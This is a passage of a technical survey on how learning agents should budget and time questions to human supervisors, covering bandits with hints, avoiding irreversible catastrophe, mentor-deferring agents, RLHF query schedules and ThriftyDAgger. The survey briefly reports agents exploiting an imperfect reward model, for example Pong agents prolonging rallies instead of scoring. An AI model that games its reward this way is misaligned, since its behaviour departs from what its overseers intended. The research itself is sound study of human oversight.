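With 31,600 questions, the agent matches the rate of an agent that sees every loss but never asks. With 100,000 questions, getting the answer before acting lowers the rate from about 3,160 to 100.

Getting the answer before acting hardly helps when the budget is small. If the assistant's budget has to hold only on average, 500 questions give a bound of 921 errors when the answers come first and 960 when they come afterwards. With 2,000 questions, the bounds are 58 and 480.

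Human reviewers can't always answer in time. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) criticizes the usual assumption that they respond immediately, since posts wait in a queue when reviewers are busy. A platform can hold a post until the verdict arrives to avoid a wrong decision, but this delays harmless posts, while acting sooner loses the benefit of asking first. The paper's algorithm therefore weighs the harm from delay against the harm from wrong decisions.

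### Comparing two options, with some wrong answers

A reviewer may find it too hard to name the best of many actions. Bhaskara, Gollapudi and colleagues (2022), in *Online Learning and Bandits with Queried Hints*, studied an easier question, in which the agent picks two options and learns which will do better in the current round. If the agent can ask this in every round and sees every option's loss afterwards, its regret doesn't grow with the number of rounds, T.

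Di Gregorio, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Sublinear Noisy Probes*, limit these comparisons to B rounds and allow each answer to be wrong with probability δ. The agent sees all losses after every round. When it asks, it does the following:

1. Pick two policies independently, each with probability proportional to its weight.
2. Ask which of the two will do better on this request.
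3. Follow either the policy that the human named or the other one.
4. Once the losses are known, update the weights of the policies and the record of whether trusting the human would have been right.

Comparing two policies is nearly as good as asking for the best one because the comparison helps most when the agent would otherwise perform badly. Suppose policies with 90% of the weight are right about a request and the rest are wrong. Following one policy drawn at random by weight gives a 10% chance of error. Drawing two and following the better one reduces this to 1%, because both have to be wrong. The gain of 9 percentage points equals the variance of the loss under the agent's weights. Hedge's regret also grows with this variance, so comparisons help more on sequences where Hedge performs badly.

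Wrong answers multiply the gain by 1 − 2δ. If the human in this example is wrong 20% of the time, the chance of error falls from 10% to 4.6% instead of 1%. The rate for the whole run becomes:

min(√T, T / (B × |1 − 2δ|))

With a million rounds and 10,000 comparisons, the rate depends on the human's accuracy as follows:

| Chance of a wrong answer | Rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 10% | 125 |
| 25% | 200 |
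| 40% | 500 |
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 75% | 200 |
| 90% | 125 |

A human who is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as one who is wrong 10% of the time, because the agent can do the opposite of what the human says. The agent doesn't need to know δ in advance. A second copy of Hedge learns from the rounds with questions whether to trust or invert the answers, and this doesn't change the order of the regret. If the human is wrong exactly half the time, the answers carry no information and the regret grows at the ordinary √T rate.

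Di Gregorio and colleagues prove that this rate is optimal for a finite list of policies, including its dependence on the number of policies. They also extend the method to choices from a continuous range, such as how much to refund. The rate then has an extra factor of ln T and another that depends on how many quantities the agent has to choose.

The constants in this bound are much larger than those for best-action queries. With 10 policies, a million rounds and a human who is always right, the proven bound is lower than Hedge's ordinary bound only when there are more than about 54,000 comparisons. The guarantee also assumes the same δ in every round. A reviewer who is usually right but always misjudges one kind of post doesn't fit this model, and inverting all of that reviewer's answers would make most of them wrong.

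### Why the adversary must not foresee a question

All these rates hold only if the adversary fixes each round's losses without knowing whether the agent will ask in that round. Di Gregorio and colleagues explain that an adversary who could foresee a question would set every loss in that round to zero. The agent would then gain nothing by asking, and its regret would be of order √(T − B). With a million rounds and 10,000 questions, this is about 995 instead of 100.

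On a moderation platform, this could happen if spammers knew when the reviewers were on duty and posted only harmless messages during those hours. If the platform also learned only from its reviewers, its regret could grow in proportion to T, as it can in label-efficient prediction whenever the questions are predictable.

Plaut and colleagues extend the analysis of the case where feedback comes only from questions. Their extension covers adversaries who react to earlier rounds but can't foresee the next question, and they use it in their method for handling irreversible errors.

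Random timing matters less when rounds are drawn independently from the same distribution. A question then has the same expected benefit for the current decision in any round, so the agent can ask all B questions at the start. Russo and colleagues show that when feedback comes only from questions, an agent can ask in the first B rounds, commit to the policy with the lowest average loss, and still achieve the best rate up to logarithmic factors.

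### When the agent sees only the result of its own action

Russo and colleagues left open what happens under bandit feedback, where the agent sees only the reward of the action it took. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves that questions barely help in the worst case. With T rounds and B questions, regret stays at order √(T − B). In a million rounds, 100,000 questions lower that square root only from 1,000 to about 949. An ordinary bandit algorithm achieves this order of regret, up to logarithmic factors, if it asks its questions in any B rounds.

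In their hard case, each of two actions is the best one in a random half of the rounds. One is still better overall, because its reward is almost as high as the other's whenever it isn't the best. Asking a question therefore gains almost nothing over always taking this action. The answers don't help the agent find it either, since they name both actions equally often and the rewards from following them look the same whichever action is better overall. The agent would notice the difference at once if it saw both rewards in the same round, but it sees only one at a time, so natural variation hides the difference.

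This construction works only if the rewards of the two actions are correlated. If they are independent of each other and across rounds, Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that the agent can again achieve a rate of min(T/B, √(T − B)), up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the number of actions. Their algorithm uses its B questions in the first B rounds, discards all the data from them, and then runs UCB-V, a bandit algorithm that learns faster when rewards vary less.

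Independence helps because it makes questions valuable when rewards are hard to learn from. Suppose two actions each succeed about half the time. Telling them apart takes many trials, but at least one of them succeeds in about 75% of rounds, so 10,000 questions add about 2,500 successes. This exceeds the regret of order 1,000 from the rest of a million rounds. If both actions succeed about 99% of the time, a question adds at most one percentage point to the success rate, but UCB-V needs far fewer trials to detect a given difference.

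The assistant's policies probably aren't independent, because they all handle the same request and most of them succeed when it is easy. In that case, a designer can ask the supervisor to score every policy's recommendation as well, which gives the agent the richer feedback that Russo and colleagues assume. With that feedback, 100,000 questions in a million rounds give a rate of 100 instead of 949. The extra scoring improves the rate only above about 31,600 questions, because with fewer than that an ordinary bandit algorithm does at least as well.

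## When a mistake cannot be undone

In the problems so far, an agent can make up for its errors later. An assistant might handle 10,000 requests and make 100 more errors than its best policy would. That is a good result if each error is a wrongly refused refund, but a bad one if each error has a 5% chance of permanently destroying the company's customer records, because the chance of getting through 100 such errors without losing the records is only 0.6%.

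A budget fixed in advance can make an irreversible mistake likely. The agent needs to ask whenever it meets a situation unlike any it has asked about before, and the number of such situations depends on the environment, not on the budget. Plaut and colleagues therefore require only that the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question approach zero, and they look for an agent that stays almost as safe as the human it consults.

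### Multiplying the chances of survival

In their model, the human is a mentor with a fixed policy. In each round, the agent either acts on its own or asks the mentor what to do and then does it. The payoff of an action is the chance that it doesn't cause a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair, such as a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error. Multiplying the payoffs of all T rounds gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, and regret compares this chance for the mentor and the agent in the same situations:

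Regret = (mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe) − (agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe)

The agent never sees the payoffs. In reality, it would find out only whether a catastrophe had happened, not how likely it had been. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

Avoiding catastrophe requires more than regret per round going to zero. If the risk per round is 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds in a run, it goes to zero as T grows. But in a run of 10,000 rounds the risk is 1% per round, and the agent has practically no chance of getting through all of them. Even with a risk of 1/T, or 0.01% per round, its chance is only 37%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret of a run to go to zero as T grows. An agent that faces a longer run has to be more careful from the first round, but its regret doesn't have to fall during the run.

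### Why too few questions lead to catastrophe

Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question goes to zero, worst-case regret goes to 1, meaning that the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe where the mentor would certainly avoid one. The result holds even if the situations are independent random draws and the agent knows all of them in advance.

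In the proof, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The range consists of many equal sections, and a separate coin flip decides which action is safe in each. The safe action has a payoff of 1, while the other action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section but dips in the middle. An answer in one section gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in every section it hasn't asked about.

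The proof uses more sections than there are questions but fewer than there are rounds. If there were fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask in all of them. If there were too many, each section would be so narrow that a wrong guess could do little harm, because a constant L limits how fast risk can rise between similar situations. With f sections, the risk from a wrong guess is at most L/(2f). If there were as many sections as rounds and L were 1, an agent that guessed wrong every time would still have a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

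Suppose L is 1, there are 1,000 sections, and the assistant asks one question the first time it enters each section. Its 500 questions run out after about 690 requests. Half of the other 9,300 requests fall in sections it never asked about, and it handles half of those wrongly. Each of these roughly 2,330 errors has an average 0.025% risk of causing a catastrophe, so the assistant has about a 44% chance of causing one. A better schedule can't solve the problem, because 500 questions can cover at most 500 of the 1,000 sections.

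If there are always twice as many sections as questions, this chance depends almost entirely on how often the agent asks. Over a long run, it is 95% for an agent that asks in 1% of rounds and 99.8% for one that asks in 0.5%.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The mentor's policy in this proof can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. Their algorithm works as follows:

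1. Make a finite list of candidate policies, at least one of which closely matches the mentor's.
2. In each round, use Hedge to pick a candidate.
3. With a fixed probability p, ask the mentor and use the answer to update the weights of all the candidates.
4. Find the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor chose the action that the candidate now recommends. If it is more than a distance r away, ask the mentor and follow the answer.
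5. If neither step led to a question, do what the candidate recommends.

Suppose a candidate recommends deleting an account that has been inactive for 30 months. If the mentor once deleted an account inactive for 31 months, the assistant may go ahead. If the nearest account the mentor deleted had been inactive for 60 months, the assistant asks. An earlier answer to keep an account at 29 months makes no difference, because it doesn't support deletion.

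The regret bound has two factors:

Regret ≤ (rounds in which the candidate disagrees with the mentor) × L × r

The random questions limit the number of disagreements, according to Russo and colleagues' analysis. The distance check limits the harm from each disagreement. It relies on local generalization, the assumption that copying what the mentor did in a situation at distance r changes the risk by at most Lr. Hedge alone would make few errors, but any of them could be disastrous.

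Let n be the number of numerical features that describe a situation. Plaut and colleagues set r to T^(−2/(2n+1)) and p to T^(−1/(4n+2)). Up to constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

- regret of order T^(−1/(2n+1))
- questions of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

With one feature and a million rounds, the candidate disagrees with the mentor about 100 times and r is 0.0001, so the regret is about 0.01. The table leaves out constants and logarithms:

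| Rounds | Regret, n = 1 | Questions, n = 1 | Regret, n = 10 | Questions, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 2,150 (22%) | 0.65 | 8,030 (80%) |
| 1 million | 0.010 | 100,000 (10%) | 0.52 | 720,000 (72%) |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 32 million (3.2%) | 0.37 | 610 million (61%) |

Halving the share of rounds with a question takes a run 64 times as long with one feature and more than four trillion times as long with 10 features. The guarantee for 10 features is even weaker than it looks in the table, because the regret bound also contains a factor of ln T. Counting only that extra factor, the bound stays above 1, and so guarantees nothing, until the run exceeds 10^41 rounds.

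The saving is so small because the answers have to cover the space of possible situations. If each feature ranges from 0 to 1, having an answer within about 0.1 of every situation takes on the order of 10 questions with one feature and 10 billion with 10 features. Doubling the range of every feature doubles the number of questions with one feature and multiplies it by 1,024 with 10 features. A cap of 500 questions stays the same regardless of the number of features or their range.

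The distance r stays constant during a run. The agent asks less often over time because fewer situations remain unfamiliar. If a new kind of situation appears near the end, the agent asks about it as readily as it would have at the start. This makes sense when payoffs multiply, because a catastrophe in the last round is as bad as one in the first.

### Which policies the agent can learn safely

The guarantee covers two kinds of policy class. The first has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations on which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. A single cut-off on a line has a VC dimension of 1. For these classes, the guarantee holds when an adversary can influence how likely each situation is but can't concentrate the probability on a few chosen points. The second kind has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure, and the guarantee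 then holds even when the adversary chooses every situation exactly.

Cut-offs on a line have an infinite Littlestone dimension, so an adversary can force errors in proportion to T, as in the midpoint example from *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can still avoid catastrophe in this case. Under local generalization, a wrong action very close to the cut-off adds almost no risk, so the agent can make many such errors without causing a catastrophe.

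Their method for a single feature divides the line into intervals of width 1/g. The agent asks once in each interval it visits and applies the answer to the whole interval. After using an interval for T/g rounds, it splits the interval in half and asks again in each half it visits. For a single cut-off and situations between 0 and 1, the agent asks at most 5g questions and has a regret of at most 4LT/g².

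If L is 1, asking 50,000 questions in a million rounds keeps the added chance of catastrophe below 4%. Asking in the same share of 10,000 rounds gives a bound of 4, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. With a tight budget, safety therefore depends on the number of questions as well as the share of rounds in which the agent asks.

These results depend on local generalization. Without it, any departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible with a vanishing share of questions, even for some classes with a finite VC dimension and random situations.

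The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor. If the mentor will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually, matching the mentor has little value. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for applications that have no reliably safe mentor.

### When actions have lasting consequences

The model so far has two limits. The agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe, and regret compares its actions with the mentor's in the same situations, even if the mentor would never have ended up in them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that also earn rewards, whose actions affect what happens next, and that cannot start over.

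Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between "Heaven" and "Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and an agent without help can't tell which is which. Some definitions of regret would not penalize an agent that ends up in Hell, since its actions there make no difference. They instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent in Hell falls further behind in every round.

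Their proof has three steps, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one:

1. Start with any algorithm that learns from an answer in every round, and let it learn only from about k randomly chosen rounds. If its regret over k rounds is at most R, its regret over T rounds is at most RT/k.
2. Add the check for unfamiliar situations. Errors are now rare, and each one adds little risk.
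3. Apply the same algorithm to the problem with rewards. If its regret for avoiding catastrophe is at most R, the agent earns at most (T + 1)R less than the mentor.

The third step works because each small departure from the mentor's actions only slightly changes the probabilities of what happens next. Over the whole run, these departures change the chance of being in any given set of situations by at most R. Since rewards are between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most R per round from this change, or TR in total. Acting differently from the mentor in the same situations adds at most another R to the loss.

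Both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, this is about 32,000 with one feature and 534,000 with 10. With 10 features, the agent asks in more than half of the rounds and may still lose more than half of the reward. Plaut and colleagues point out that an earlier bound for environments where every error is recoverable has the same exponent. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from the number of features rather than from the danger of irrecoverable errors.

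The proof also assumes that local generalization holds for how one situation leads to the next. This assumption can fail if the features are badly chosen. Two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable description would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent needs to measure exactly how far each new situation is from earlier ones, though it doesn't need to know the whole description. In practice, that would take a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

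Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because listing the candidate policies takes too much computation. They expect that giving the agent recorded examples at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions, because it would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

### Asking when possible worlds disagree

A Bayesian agent doesn't need to measure distances to decide when to ask. It assigns a probability to each of several models of the world and asks when an action looks dangerous in a model it can't rule out.

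Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) explain in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in every computable environment has to keep trying everything. Unless the environment offers near-perfect rewards forever, the agent will eventually either destroy itself or become unable to, which for a capable agent means being incapacitated. Their alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more, and because there is only a finite amount to learn, the chance of a handover goes to zero.

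In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the world and about how a human advisor behaves. It picks one at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It discards hypotheses that become too unlikely. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would never take that action under at least one of the remaining hypotheses. If so, it lets the advisor act instead.

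This method requires an advisor who never takes an action that leads into a trap and who takes the best action with at least some minimum probability. The agent can therefore learn to outperform a safe but mediocre advisor. An advisor who falls into a trap once in 10,000 rounds doesn't meet the requirement.

Kosoy proves that an agent looking about H rounds ahead can have regret of order H^(3/4) with on the order of H^(1/4) handovers. For H = 10,000, H^(3/4) is 1,000 and H^(1/4) is 10. With 10 hypotheses, 10 actions and an advisor who takes the best action 10% of the time, the other quantities in the problem multiply the number of handovers by about 560, before an unspecified constant. The method also assumes a finite number of possible situations, so it doesn't have to cover a continuous space.

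*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of world-models. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, say 95%. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case reward across those models is highest. It is more likely to defer to its mentor when the mentor seems able to earn much more than this worst-case reward. If every available policy has a worst-case reward of zero, it must defer.

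This pessimism makes the agent avoid causing things that have never happened. Suppose nobody has ever deleted the company's main database. The agent's observations are then equally consistent with the true model of the world and with one in which all rewards stop once the database is gone. If the agent considers the second model, deleting the database has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will either do something else or defer to the mentor. Designers don't have to list the database, or any other particular danger, in advance.

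The chance that the agent ever causes a given event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the probability of the model with the zero rewards relative to that of the true model. If w is 1% and c is 0.1, β must be at least 99.999% for this bound to be 1% or less. With β at 95%, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. A period in which the mentor takes every action can raise w before the agent starts to act on its own.

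Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring goes to zero. But they don't bound how many times it defers, so a designer can't use the result to choose a budget. The agent also needs too much computation to build, except with very simple sets of models.

### When the questions run out

An agent with a hard cap on questions can still avoid catastrophe if the cap is high enough. Plaut and colleagues show that if an agent asks at most g questions on average, a cap of √(gT) adds at most √(g/T) to its regret. The bound √(g/T) is the largest possible chance that the agent reaches the cap, and the proof assumes that a catastrophe follows whenever the agent reaches it and still needs to ask.

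If an agent needs 500 questions on average in 10,000 rounds, the cap would be about 2,240 questions and would add at most 22 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If it needs 5,000 on average in a million rounds, the cap would be about 70,700 and would add at most 7 points. The designer has to set the cap at several times the number of questions the agent needs.

If the agent meets an unfamiliar situation after its last question, it can use the earlier answers to compare actions. Under local generalization, copying the mentor's action from a situation at distance d adds at most L × d to the risk, so the agent can take the action with the nearest supporting answer even if it doesn't know L. This is still risky when d is large. Cohen and Hutter's agent has no such fallback, because its guarantee requires it to defer whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

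An agent can also abstain instead of asking for help. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), the agent has no mentor but may abstain in any round, and a single action can do unlimited harm. It can still keep its regret sublinear by learning only from inputs that aren't too unfamiliar, unless every input is very different from what it knows. Abstaining prevents harm, but unlike a mentor's answer, it doesn't show the agent what to do next time.

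In the example with 1,000 sections, an assistant that halted in every section it hadn't asked about would avoid the 44% chance of catastrophe but leave about 4,650 of its 10,000 requests unhandled. The designer could at least see from this backlog that the budget is too small before any damage is done.

All this assumes that doing nothing is harmless. An assistant can leave an account alone until someone is available, but a self-driving car that stops in a fast lane or a surgical robot that stops mid-operation may cause the catastrophe it is trying to avoid. Plaut and colleagues model halting like any other action, with its own chance of catastrophe, so the agent has to learn from the mentor when halting is safe.

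Where stopping halfway is dangerous, the agent should decide before starting a task whether it can finish it. It could reserve its last 50 questions for tasks already under way and turn down unfamiliar new ones. A threshold for asking that rises as the agent uses up its questions doesn't provide this protection, because it can block a question during a task the agent can no longer safely abandon.

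## Early or late in experiments with learned rewards and demonstrations

An agent should ask early if each answer stays useful for the rest of the run. Efroni and colleagues proved that an agent loses nothing by asking all its questions first if every round presents the same situation. Agents that learn by practising don't meet this condition, because the situations they face depend on how well they perform. For example, a robot that can't stand up yet can't ask about its own walking. Several experiments have tested how much this matters, but few gave every schedule the same number of questions.

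### Questions about an agent that is still learning

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on simulated robot tasks and Atari games without showing them the score. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned from these choices to predict how good any behaviour was, and the agent learned to maximize the predicted reward. People answered 700 questions per robot task and 5,500 per game, so each answer influenced thousands of later actions.

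Christiano and colleagues asked questions less often as training went on. In the robot tasks, they asked a quarter of the questions at the start, about the random movements of an untrained agent. After T frames of training, the rate of asking was proportional to 2,000,000/(T + 2,000,000), so it halved over the first two million frames. The games used the same formula with five million in place of two million. Over 50 million frames, that formula puts about three quarters of the questions in the first half and lowers the rate to one eleventh of its initial level. They explain that the reward model needs to be good from the start but also has to adapt as the agent reaches new states.

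They didn't compare this schedule with an even one, but they did test asking every question at the start. The robot tasks used the same number of answers as before, and the games used slightly fewer. The agents did poorly because the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and they learned to exploit what it missed. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

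In the games, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that new answers would carry enough weight. By the end of a run, it no longer used the first 2,500 of its 5,500 answers.

The test of early questions used a simulated judge that knew the true score. In the games, real people's answers often worked only as well as 40% fewer answers from a simulated judge. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people's uneven pace of answering may be one reason, because it can concentrate the answers on a narrow range of situations.

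### Falling, even and rising schedules

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared three schedules with the same total number of questions. The agent asked its questions in sessions during training, and the number per session stayed even, fell or rose. If the even schedule had 200 questions per session, the falling one started with 400 and the rising one with 100. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a target. A simulated judge always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and the results covered ten runs per schedule.

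Neither the falling nor the rising schedule gave a big gain in most tasks, and Lee and colleagues describe both as less effective than even spacing. They show the results only as learning curves, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

This is consistent with the failure of asking every question at the start, because all three schedules kept asking as the agent improved. The learning algorithm, PEBBLE, may also have made timing less important. It lets the agent explore on its own before the first session, so the first questions cover more varied behaviour. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards for all stored experience, so a late answer can still improve what the agent learns from earlier practice.

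The choice of questions made a clearer difference. In the four-legged walking task, asking about pairs of clips on which the reward model was uncertain worked better than choosing pairs at random. *SENIOR* (2025) supports this with budgets of 150 to 1,000 questions on two robot tasks. Its method for choosing questions reached nearly 100% success at locking a door with 250 answers, while other methods needed 1,000 or more.

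### Advice from one agent to another

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied the same timing problem with a trained agent as the teacher. The teacher could tell a student the best action only 1,000 times in Pac-Man, about half the moves in one well-played game, while the student practised for 1,000 games. They compared four ways of using this budget:

- Early advising gives advice on the first 1,000 moves.
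- Importance advising gives advice only when the best and worst actions differ in expected score by at least a set threshold.
- Mistake correcting adds a further condition: the student announces its move, and the teacher gives advice only if the move is wrong.
- Predictive advising replaces the announcement with the teacher's prediction of the student's move.

Students that used a simple description of the game reached about 2,600 points per game, and those that used a better description reached about 3,800. When teacher and student used the same description, early advising helped the weaker students a lot but made no significant difference for the stronger ones. Importance advising was slightly better than early advising, and mistake correcting was better still. Torrey and Taylor tested the students without advice, so the gains came from what the students had learned.

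The best teachers still used their budgets early. Those with weaker students gave most of their advice within the first 10 games. For stronger students with equally strong teachers, the best settings spread advice over 20 games with importance advising, 60 with predictive advising and 100 with mistake correcting. Even the slowest finished in the first tenth of training. These results support being selective at the start of training, but not saving advice for the end.

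A weaker teacher had another reason to give advice early, because its advice was useful only until the student surpassed it. The comparison somewhat favours the selective methods, since Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of agents and reported the best. They found a similar but smaller benefit from selectivity in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Each teacher could give advice 100 times, and the best teachers reached that limit within about 10 to 20 attempts.

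The follow-up *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) found that, in Pac-Man, a teacher's consistency matters as well as its average score.

### ThriftyDAgger: asking a person to take over

A robot can also ask a person to take control for a while. Demonstrations recorded in advance often leave gaps, because a small error can put the robot in a state the person never demonstrated. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot request new demonstrations when it reaches a novel or risky state.

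To measure novelty, the robot trains several versions of its policy on different random samples of the demonstrations. The more their chosen movements differ, the more novel the state. To measure risk, another network estimates the robot's chance of completing the task from its current state, giving less weight to success further in the future. Risk is 1 minus this estimate. A robot trying to place a ring over a peg may be in a familiar state and still be likely to fail.

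The method works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a target rate for requests, such as 1% of time steps.
2. The robot sets its novelty threshold at the level that 1% of all the states it has visited exceed, and sets its risk threshold in the same way.
3. If either measure is above its threshold, the robot asks the person to take over.
4. The robot takes control back when its intended movement is close to the person's and its risk is below the median for the states it has visited.
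5. After each episode, the robot retrains on all the person's actions so far.

If the robot has visited 5,000 states, its risk threshold is the level that only the riskiest 50 exceed. The robot must meet a stricter condition to take control back than to ask for help, which makes interventions longer but less frequent.

Requests can exceed the target rate. Each of the two thresholds has a target of 1%, so together they can produce requests on up to 2% of steps. In one experiment, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. The target also doesn't limit how long each intervention lasts. In successful training episodes of that experiment, the person controlled the robot for about 44 of 104 steps, or 42%.

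Because the thresholds depend on every state visited so far, they adjust slowly. Suppose the robot aims to ask about 1% of states and its risk has always been spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so the threshold is 0.495. If the task becomes harder and risk now ranges from 0 to 1, about half of the new states exceed the threshold at first, and the robot asks far more often than its target. If the task becomes easier, the robot may ask almost nothing for a long time. The data-stream method of Zliobaite and colleagues, which checks only the recent rate of questions, would return to its target sooner.

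Hoque and colleagues first tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. Each robot started with 30 demonstrations, and those that could get help then trained for 10,000 steps. The table gives the number of human actions per successful training episode and how often the trained robot succeeded alone:

| Method | When the person takes over | Human actions | Successes in 100 attempts |
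|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Never | – | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | The robot expects to act differently from the person | 20 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | As above, but for longer | 13 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | The person decides | 20 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | The state is risky | 35 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | The state is novel | 8 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger | The state is novel or risky | 44 | 73 |

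Behaviour cloning received extra demonstrations in advance, roughly matching the average number of human actions the other methods used. It still succeeded only 24 times, which suggests that demonstrations are more useful when they start from states the robot has reached. But SafeDAgger did no better, so asking during training isn't enough if the robot chooses the wrong moments. ThriftyDAgger wasn't compared with the other methods at equal budgets, because it used about twice as many human actions per episode as HG-DAgger.

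A study with 10 human operators gives a fairer comparison. Each operator supervised three simulated robots for 350 time steps per method and played a memory card game when no robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch the robots all the time, so they couldn't play.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Robot successes | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
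| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the operators did less work for the robots and achieved more. When a real surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs, it succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 10 with HG-DAgger and none with behaviour cloning.

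Hoque and colleagues suggest that the target rate could be higher during training than after deployment, when the robot is usually better at its task. They tested only a constant target, so their results don't show whether lowering it over time would be better.

### What recent experiments add

More recent studies mostly vary which questions the agent asks or how many. None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments discussed here compares early, even and late schedules while keeping the number of human answers the same, so the experiment by Lee and colleagues is still the most direct test.

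The finding that early answers become outdated has held up with language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on choices between two responses to the same prompt. In the baseline, every question compared responses from the initial model. The online versions updated the model after every 64 choices, so the questions always compared its current responses. The best online version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the baseline with 200,000.

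Timing accounts for only part of this tenfold saving. The best version also used an ensemble of 100 reward predictors to select the pair of answers they disagreed on most. An online version without this selection also beat the baseline, so keeping the questions up to date seems to help on its own. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for the human judge. Every version asked one question per prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent should ask more often at the start.

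Fewer late questions may be enough to keep a reward model up to date. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly adapts a reward model trained on early preferences to the language model's current responses. The method sped up training and improved results on a separate test set.

Researchers still use falling schedules. The system in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) asks people for ratings more often at the start of training. It also divides poor behaviour into finer categories then, because almost everything the agent does is still poor and a coarse scale would give most clips the same rating.

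*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes timing questions by the agent's progress instead of a fixed schedule. The agent asks when its performance falls by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps, then waits before asking again. A hard cap limits the total number of questions. An agent that improves steadily saves its questions, while one that gets stuck early may use them all up.

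The exact division of a budget may not matter much. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) examines how to divide a fixed budget between labels for supervised fine-tuning and labels for the reinforcement learning that follows. With tolerances of 2% to 10%, a wide range of divisions comes close to the best result, and the range widens for larger models. The two stages use different kinds of label, so this isn't a direct test of timing, but it fits the small differences Lee and colleagues found.

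### How far answers carry over

In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measure more directly how much answers help with later decisions. A small language model worked through 150 web tasks in a fixed order. After a failure, it could ask GPT-4o, a stronger model, to demonstrate the task. Only the small model's first attempt at each task counted, so a demonstration could improve the score only by helping with later tasks.

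Without a teacher, the small model succeeded on 14 tasks. Learning to copy the successful demonstrations raised this to about 17, after 128 calls to the teacher. Learning from the contrast between its own failure and the teacher's success raised it to 41 or 50, depending on the training method, with about 100 calls, or roughly one extra success for every three or four calls. On a second set of 125 simpler tasks, the contrast methods raised successes from 30 to about 38 or 45, and copying didn't help. Whether asking early is worthwhile therefore depends on how well the agent learns from the answers.

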